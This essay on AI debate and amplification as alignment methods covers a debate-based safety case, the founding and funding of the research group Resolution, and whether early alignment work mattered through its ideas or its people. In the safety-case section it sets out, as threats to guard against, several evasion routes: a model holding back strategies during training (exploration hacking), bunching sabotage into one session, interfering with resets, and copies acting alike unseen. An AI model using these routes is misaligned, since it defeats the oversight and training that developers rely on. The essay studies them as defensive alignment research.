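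The company keeps one copy of the model in a data centre with no outside connection. It sends in a research question, lets the model work for perhaps 12 hours, receives a paper that would have taken people one to two weeks, and resets everything. A second copy gives advice to staff but can't run code. The company trained both copies by debate and keeps training them this way as they work. Questions that involve value judgements are off limits.

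The argument has four main claims: that training has taught the model to play the debate game well, that playing well means giving mostly correct answers, that this stays true during use, and that the remaining mistakes can't do serious harm. The table divides these claims into their main premises and rates the evidence for each, taking the 2026 theorem into account.

| Premise | Evidence | How strong it is |
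|---|---|---|
| **1. Good play:** affordable winning strategies exist | The prover-estimator theorem | A proof, under the conditions above |
| Training has levelled off | Shrinking gains and spot checks | Easy to collect once there is a model |
| It has levelled off at the best strategies | Results for much simpler games | Weak |
| The model isn't avoiding strategies on purpose | Several untested ideas | Missing |
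| **2. Correct answers:** a debate gives the result that exploring every argument would | The same theorem | A proof, under the same conditions |
| Exploring every argument would lead to the truth | Theoretical arguments | Open to serious objections |
| Judges make few systematic errors | Trial debates with people, mostly still to be done | Weak |
| Small errors in the parts don't change the conclusion | None; the authors left this box blank | Missing |
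| **3. Use:** the error rate stays low | Continued training | Plausible if the company sets it up correctly |
| **4. Harm:** sabotage takes more bad actions than the model can get away with | Analysis of possible attacks, and a calculation | Hypothetical |

Buhl and colleagues' biggest worry about gaps in the first claim is exploration hacking. A model might avoid trying a high-reward strategy to keep training from reinforcing it. For example, a debater could never use a certain good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Training would then appear finished even though better play was possible.

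One proposed test is to keep Alice fixed while training Bob further. If her reward hardly drops, she probably wasn't holding back. Another is to use the Alignment Research Center's heuristic explanations to work out why training stopped. The team expected to need new methods for looking inside models and did not yet know how to get a reliable guarantee.

For the fourth claim, suppose the model takes 1,000 actions in each session and 1% of them are bad, an average of ten per session. Ten bad actions in a session would be harmless if sabotage takes at least 50, but the model could keep the same average by taking 200 in one session out of twenty and none in the others. The company resets the data centre after each session to prevent this kind of coordination. Buhl and colleagues concede that the model might interfere with the resets, and that separate copies might act alike without communicating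 because they are the same model.

Before anyone uses a finished paper, it must also pass several debates about whether it contains false claims. If a paper with false claims had a 10% chance of passing each debate and the results were independent, it would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing three. But the debates probably wouldn't be independent, because the judges would share blind spots.

The argument applies only where a few bad actions can't cause a catastrophe. If a single action could cause one, retraining would come too late, and the third and fourth claims would fail. The team hopes that models in safer settings could do some of the research needed for dangerous ones. They concluded that their argument was "not strong with current techniques" and used its gaps to plan the UK institute's alignment research.

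*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises safety cases for AI alignment more generally. In industries with a long history of safety cases, engineers use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas AI researchers have tended to write them to justify releasing a finished model. The criticism fits the debate sketch only partly, since the sketch describes how to train and deploy a model that doesn't yet exist. But the sketch concentrates on research sabotage and says little about the many ordinary ways such a system could fail.

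### Resolution

In June 2026 Irving and several colleagues from the institute's alignment team joined researchers from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how neural networks learn, to start a new organisation. They first called it Sequent, then Resolution. The founders include Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case, and Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured post in mathematics to direct research at Timaeus. Resolution has its main office in Berkeley and plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

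Resolution is funded by Coefficient Giving, the charitable funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. The grant is worth up to $160 million, of which $108 million is certain and $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the research needs. According to Resolution, the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. The certain part is several times the £27 million that the UK's Alignment Project had raised by February 2026. Coefficient Giving is currently the only funder, so Resolution's future depends heavily on one donor's judgement.

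Debate is a small part of the plan. It appears in one of the launch post's five research areas, scalable oversight, alongside amplification and LawZero's approach. The other four are theories of how networks learn, the Alignment Research Center's heuristic arguments, game theory and the study of personas. A persona here is a set of traits that tend to occur together in a model. In one well-known experiment, a model that learned to write insecure code also began to praise dictators.

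The founders expect the areas to fill each other's gaps. The safety case offers little evidence that training will find the best strategies in a debate, and learning theory is supposed to help with that. The launch post states that debate is "useless" if its safe outcomes "cannot be reached by practical training". In return, once researchers have used learning theory to find when in training a developer can best influence a model's behaviour, scalable oversight might help them decide what behaviour to aim for. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he would bet on some combination of scalable oversight, personas and learning theory.

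He said of scalable oversight by itself that "none of the methods people are applying definitely work at scale." His test was whether anyone could write down a simplified model of a superintelligent system, one with a large store of good rules of thumb, and prove that a given oversight method works on it. He said that nobody can, though he didn't mean that the methods had been shown to fail. His own theorem doesn't pass this test, because it requires a prover who can defend every part of her argument, and he said that obfuscated arguments still have no good solution.

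Resolution hopes to prove that, under assumptions about how training works, certain kinds of training approach safe behaviour as data and training grow. It doesn't expect to prove that any real neural network is safe. Researchers would then try to make actual training match the assumptions as closely as possible. Irving complained that AI companies do hardly any theory of this kind. He thinks they have learned from decades of success to trust experiments, but those experiments can't yet include a superintelligent model.

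The founders stayed outside the companies partly so that they could speak freely if the news was bad. Irving hopes the organisation will value proofs that a method can't work as highly as proofs that it can. Complexity theorists already value negative results in this way. One of their best-known results about the P versus NP problem is that no proof that relativises can settle it.

### Using AI to do the research

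Resolution plans to spend much of its money on having AI systems do alignment research, because it thinks superintelligence could arrive within a few years. Irving expects it in two to three years, but says it could take ten. Theory should be easier to automate than experiments, because a computer can check a proof and catch a model's mistakes.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, which the launch post cites, Bowkis and colleagues warn about this plan. Even if the AI systems work as well as they can, they make mistakes, and mistakes in choosing which questions to study or which experiments matter can be very hard to catch. A developer who sees many plausible results might then conclude that a model is safe when it isn't.

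Irving told 80,000 Hours why he thinks this threatens alignment more than it threatens AI progress in general. When a poor oversight method produces a weak model, the company notices, fixes the method and tries again, but nobody would get another try if the model took over. If poor oversight methods caused one in five new models to go wrong, the chance of getting through five generations without such a failure would be about 33%.

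The interviewer objected that poor oversight should also slow AI progress, since a Go program that trains against a weak opponent plays badly. Irving agreed that some people expect this, but said DeepMind had the same problem with AlphaGo. At times the program seemed superhuman in games against itself and then lost badly to a person, so the team adjusted the training until it won. Developers can keep making such fixes as long as they can see that something is wrong, but they may see no sign of a problem in a model that is capable and misaligned.

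The prover-estimator theorem's authors jokingly thank Lean for refusing to accept Irving's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of the proof. Resolution wants to use this kind of check on a large scale. A faulty theorem still got into a public draft, and repairing it took a better definition of stability. A proof checker can reject a false theorem, but somebody still has to decide whether the definitions describe real debates. The launch post calls good definitions perhaps the hardest part of mathematics, and says that AI systems don't yet have the judgement of the best human researchers.

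## Did the ideas carry over, or the researchers?

Resolution's founders write that AI safety has too few experienced researchers who could help start new organisations, which limits how much money funders can usefully spend. Irving is one of those few. Perhaps the main return on early alignment research was the people it trained, and the methods they proposed mattered much less. For debate and amplification, the argument would go like this:

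1. Nobody adopted either proposal whole.
2. The authors went on to lead important institutions.
3. Their early work gave them the skills or the reputation to do so.
4. Without that work, those institutions would be worse or wouldn't exist.

The record mostly supports the first two claims. No project has combined all five components of the 2018 proposals, although DeepMind's debate training came close. The four authors and Barnes have run or helped to run Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center, METR, Redwood, Resolution and research at two government institutes. Hindsight explains part of this, since Barnes belongs to the group only because of what she did later, and people may remember the two papers partly because their authors became prominent.

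The ideas can also be useful in part, so the lack of a complete system doesn't show that they failed. Irving told 80,000 Hours that, as far as he can tell, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all plan to rely on some version of scalable oversight.

### Where the authors' standing came from

Christiano and Amodei had influence before either proposal existed. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy disclosed in *OpenAI General Support* (2017) that both men were already its technical advisers and shared a house with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The RLHF paper came out three months later, and the debate paper more than a year later.

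RLHF probably did more for the authors' reputations than debate or amplification. When Resolution presented Irving's record to possible recruits and funders, it listed his early role in RLHF first, then the teams he led that built DeepMind's first large language models, and then the theory of debate. In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Patel introduced Christiano as the man who led the invention of RLHF and now headed the Alignment Research Center, and didn't mention amplification. Introductions are a crude measure of standing, since hosts pick what listeners will recognise, but recognition is much of standing. According to *Diary of a Doomer*, an essay on the history of arguments about AI risk, other researchers eventually took an interest in alignment because its methods were useful for large language models, a description that fits RLHF much better than debate.

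But RLHF and amplification are hard to separate. Irving recalls that when he arrived at OpenAI in 2017, Christiano was already writing down alignment schemes that used language to break reasoning into parts. That summer Christiano and Alec Radford, who built OpenAI's early language models, tried RLHF on language, and it didn't work. Ziegler and colleagues got it working two years later. They worked on it partly because amplification and debate would need RLHF to work on text, which is the use that made RLHF famous.

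The early work may also have improved the researchers' judgement about where AI was heading. Irving says that the success of AlphaGo, which combined explicit search with trained intuition, encouraged him and his colleagues to design alignment methods around written reasoning. By 2018 he thought that language models and reinforcement learning could lead to human-level AI. He promised Amodei a document called "Language is enough to get to AGI" and wrote it in early 2019. The forecast looks good now, but Irving chose to recall it, and he says others at OpenAI thought the same way. He also says he expected models trained to reason at length to arrive sooner than they did.

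Barnes is the best example of a researcher whose career debate made possible. She and Christiano worked together on the debate experiments before they started the team that became METR. She had other experience too, but the two probably wouldn't have become partners without the debate project.

### Who would have done the work otherwise

Able people who were at OpenAI in 2017 had many ways to reach influential posts. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose for illustration that each of the five had a 60% chance of reaching a similar post without debate or amplification. The proposals would then be responsible for two of the five careers on average. If other people would have filled those two posts and done the job 80% as well, the gain would be equivalent to 0.4 of a post. The reduction for replacements should be smaller for an organisation that one of the five founded, because without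 a founder the post might not have existed.

Other people have founded such organisations too. Apollo Research, like METR, tests models for dangerous behaviour. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Asya describes how Apollo's founder came to start it, without mentioning debate or amplification. Someone gave him Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He studied machine learning, and in early 2023 he joined MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors. He decided that the biggest danger was a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals, found that nobody was testing for it, and started Apollo.

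Asya works at Coefficient Giving, where she funds efforts to bring people into the field ("capacity building"). In 2023 her team asked people who were working, or seemed likely to work, on catastrophic risks to name the four most important influences on their careers.

| Influence | People who named it, out of 329 |
|---|---|
| University groups | 82 |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 |
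| Redwood Research | 9, including 7 for its training courses |
| MATS | 6 |

The published list includes influences that only five people named, but Christiano, Ought and the Alignment Research Center are not on it. This counts against the idea that early alignment research drew many people into the field. It is weaker evidence about what people learned after joining, because someone might join through a student group and then spend years working on debate. The funder also picked the respondents, partly to evaluate its own grants.

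Redwood's place on the list shows that one author, Shlegeris, has an organisation that trains people directly. Asya describes a student who met him at a retreat for Harvard's AI safety group, did MATS at Redwood and has worked there since. But this happened years after the amplification paper and had little to do with it.

If the main benefit of the research was the people it trained, it may have been an expensive way to train them. In 2021 Asya divided her time between technical research grants and capacity building, and came to think the capacity-building team was several times more useful, perhaps ten times. This is one person's impression, and she had reason to favor it, since she then moved to that team full-time. She also thinks the opportunities in technical research have improved a lot since.

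Shlegeris told her that MATS and Redwood had different philosophies of how to get more safety research done, and that it was very unclear which had worked better. He called MATS "at the very least competitive". He said that a rule under which people shouldn't have worked on MATS early on "seems to have gotten wrecked by posterity."

Training programmes can't replace research entirely, because they need mentors. John Wentworth, who doubted that difficult problems split into parts, mentored the current co-leader of MATS, for instance. Resolution does not plan to recruit people who still need a lot of mentoring, and the UK institute also found senior researchers much harder to hire than junior ones. Years of work on debate and amplification probably helped produce a few senior people, though other difficult research might have done so equally well.

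### What the funders thought they were paying for

Open Philanthropy's stated reasons for supporting OpenAI suggest that it was backing people more than particular ideas. OpenAI had first asked it for money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead offered general support, with Karnofsky to join the board and help oversee safety and governance. It expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership, and hoped for better careers and more respect for people who wanted to work on safety. In much of its other AI work, too, it put building a field "above supporting any particular line of research".

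Open Philanthropy gave different reasons for funding Ought. In *Ought — General Support (2018)*, published five months before the amplification paper, the first reason is that research on deliberation and amplification was "both important and neglected". The second is that Christiano was excited by the plan and Open Philanthropy trusted his judgement. Christiano also made his own grant to Ought. Later backers included the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, which explained its support in *Ought, Inc* (2023).

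| Grant | Amount | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy to OpenAI, 2017 | $30 million over three years | Partnership, board seat, building the field |
| Open Philanthropy to Ought, 2018 | $525,000 | Amplification; Christiano's judgement |
| Open Philanthropy to Ought, 2019 | $1 million over two years | Task decomposition is relevant to alignment |
| Open Philanthropy to Ought, 2020 | $1.6 million | Much the same as before |
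| Open Philanthropy to the Alignment Research Center, March 2022 | $265,000 | Methods that companies can use now and scale up later |
| Open Philanthropy to the Alignment Research Center, November 2022 | $1.25 million over two years | The same |
| Future of Life Institute to Ought, 2023 | $358,000 | Elicit; supervising how models reason as well as what they produce |

The largest grant therefore backed people and position, while the grants to Ought mainly backed an idea, though confidence in one of its inventors was part of the case. Open Philanthropy also funded research it doubted. It gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute $500,000 in 2016 despite "strong reservations about their research agenda", then $3.75 million the following year, as it explained in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support (2017)*. A grant alone is poor evidence that a funder believed in the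 recipient's ideas.

These are all reasons for giving money, and they can't show what the money achieved. Open Philanthropy planned to review the OpenAI grant in depth after three years and assess whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did. A commenter in the discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* writes that Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that it is hard to establish what any board member changed. The commenter also disputes that OpenAI might not have existed without the grant.

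The funder planned to ask whether other researchers were building on Ought's work. It said it would lean strongly towards renewal if the research looked impressive, and that other measures of success mattered less for the time being. It renewed its funding twice, but gave little explanation for the 2020 renewal beyond noting that the pros and cons looked similar and that a committee had set the amount. A count of the researchers who used Ought's results, or who left Ought for influential jobs, would be much better evidence of Ought's influence than the renewals are.

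### Ideas that travelled without their authors

Several groups that never worked with the original researchers have found a use for debate, which would be surprising if only the researchers mattered. Carro's team tested it on human judges, Elasky's team tried it on programs and puzzles, and three theorists found and repaired the error in the prover-estimator theorem. But METR became influential under Barnes without using debate, so both explanations can be partly right.

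The original authors still influenced much of this uptake. For example, Irving's institute suggested questions about scalable oversight to its grant applicants. Reputation may also have helped, since a researcher might try debate because Christiano helped to invent it. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts for *Big Picture AI Safety*, and four complained that people in the field don't think enough for themselves and that some are too willing to adopt the views of a few leaders such as Yudkowsky, Christiano and Bostrom.

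The influence of the obfuscated arguments problem is harder to explain this way. Barnes and Christiano described the problem in 2020, and then both moved on to other work. But it shaped the 2025 debate rules, and researchers still ask whether their experiments could detect it. Irving had hired Barnes and belonged to the team, yet he told 80,000 Hours that he didn't fully understand the problem until a couple of years ago, so he can't simply have brought the lesson with him from OpenAI. The finding had to be preserved in writing until he and others took it up again.

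Companies that needed to grade essays or plans would probably have tried using one model to judge another even if no one had proposed amplification. It seems less likely that someone else would soon have discovered the problem of obfuscated arguments.

So far, though, the theory has changed little about how companies build models. Resolution's founders write that none of the nonprofits working on alignment theory has yet affected how deep learning works at the largest scale. They had a reason to stress the shortcomings of small organisations, because they were arguing for a bigger one, but they were also describing their own colleagues' work.

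### Whether the early research was wasted

Nine of McLean's 17 interviewees thought that AI safety had relied too heavily on theoretical arguments. They were mostly criticising Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's case for AI risk, and only four also criticised research projects on these grounds. Interviewee Adrià Garriga-Alonso said that "the theory-only projects of the past did not work that well" and expected the same of current ones. His examples included Wentworth's research and parts of singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how networks learn that Resolution is now pursuing. He did not name debate or amplification.

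Evan Hubinger, another interviewee, replied that researchers then had no capable general-purpose models to experiment on, so theory was the best they could do. He thought the best work had since become empirical. His defence fits amplification, which its inventors could test only on small computational tasks in 2018. The defence is less necessary for debate, because Barnes's team found a way to test it without models, and those tests revealed its most important problem.

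McLean warns that his interviewees were not a representative sample. They included nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the target of several of the criticisms. He finished the interviews in February 2024, before most of the successful debate experiments with language models.

Better evidence would have to come from a comparison group, such as researchers with similar records who joined OpenAI or DeepMind in 2017 but worked on something other than alignment. If as many of them now run important institutions, the early alignment work deserves little credit for its authors' careers. To find out whether the ideas carried over, someone could ask the people who build today's model graders and critics what they had read before they started.
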